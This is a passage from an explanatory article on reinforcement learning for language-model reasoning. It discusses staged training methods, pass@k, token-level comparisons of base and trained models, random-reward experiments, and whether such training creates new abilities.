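This first stage gave the second a better starting point than imitating the human solutions, using GRPO with final rewards from the beginning, or training the model to match the predictions it made when shown the solution. It also raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in several attempts. The second stage depends on that chance because one success in a group is enough to start learning.

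Xiang and colleagues do not prove a bound on the number of samples. The base model may still have had some chance of solving the problems they selected, since a model with a 2% success rate fails 64 times in a row about a quarter of the time.

PrefixRL and ExpRL both rely on existing solutions. PrefixRL starts the model partway along a solution, so it needs text that the model can continue. ExpRL starts the model from the beginning and uses the solution only for grading, so it needs a grader that can recognise progress along a route different from that solution's.

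### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models do better on pass@1 but base models overtake them when k is large, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026).

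For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only 60% of them.

Akgül and colleagues looked for new abilities by comparing models token by token. They studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both models in a pair the same text and recorded which next token each ranked first. The top token differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. At nearly all of these, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top five. The paper's text mentions no exceptions, but its table lists them at between 0.01% and 0.12% of positions. The changes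 came mainly where the base model was most uncertain.

When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's choice at each disagreement, the accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly, because this procedure reproduces the trained model's output token by token. More informatively, a simple method without reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the trained models at about a thousandth of the cost. It adjusts the model only at uncertain positions, using a few hundred of the base model's answers to problems that it solves only some of the time.

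Experiments with random rewards also suggest that some gains come from abilities the model already had. In 2025, Shao and colleagues improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Clay and colleagues reproduced this in a Qwen model trained on a small set of mathematics problems, but training on a broad mix of prompts brought little or no improvement. In another model, OLMo 3, training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems reduced accuracy on a standard test of school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

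Clay and colleagues nevertheless argue that the limit comes from the sparse reward and that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if it rewards partial progress. Their mathematics result is weak evidence for this. The unmodified model already solved the problem 3.9% of the time, so it had a 99% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. The copy that started at 0% never learned it. Xiang and colleagues report an improvement in pass@k, which is better evidence because merely concentrating on a few familiar solutions would not produce it.

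The token comparison doesn't rule out new abilities either. On a two-action lock, every correct action is among a random agent's top two choices, but the agent still needs 2^H attempts to produce the full correct sequence. If training changes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution, and the base model would have chosen each of them with probability 0.2, the base model makes all 20 choices about once in 10^14 attempts. Nobody would find such a solution by sampling from the base model, even though each token was a plausible choice.

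A language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts one allows. Training that makes individual steps more reliable can bring a problem within that number of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.9, the model's chance of solving a 50-step problem rises from one in 10^15 to one in 194, which is high enough to begin training on the problem itself.
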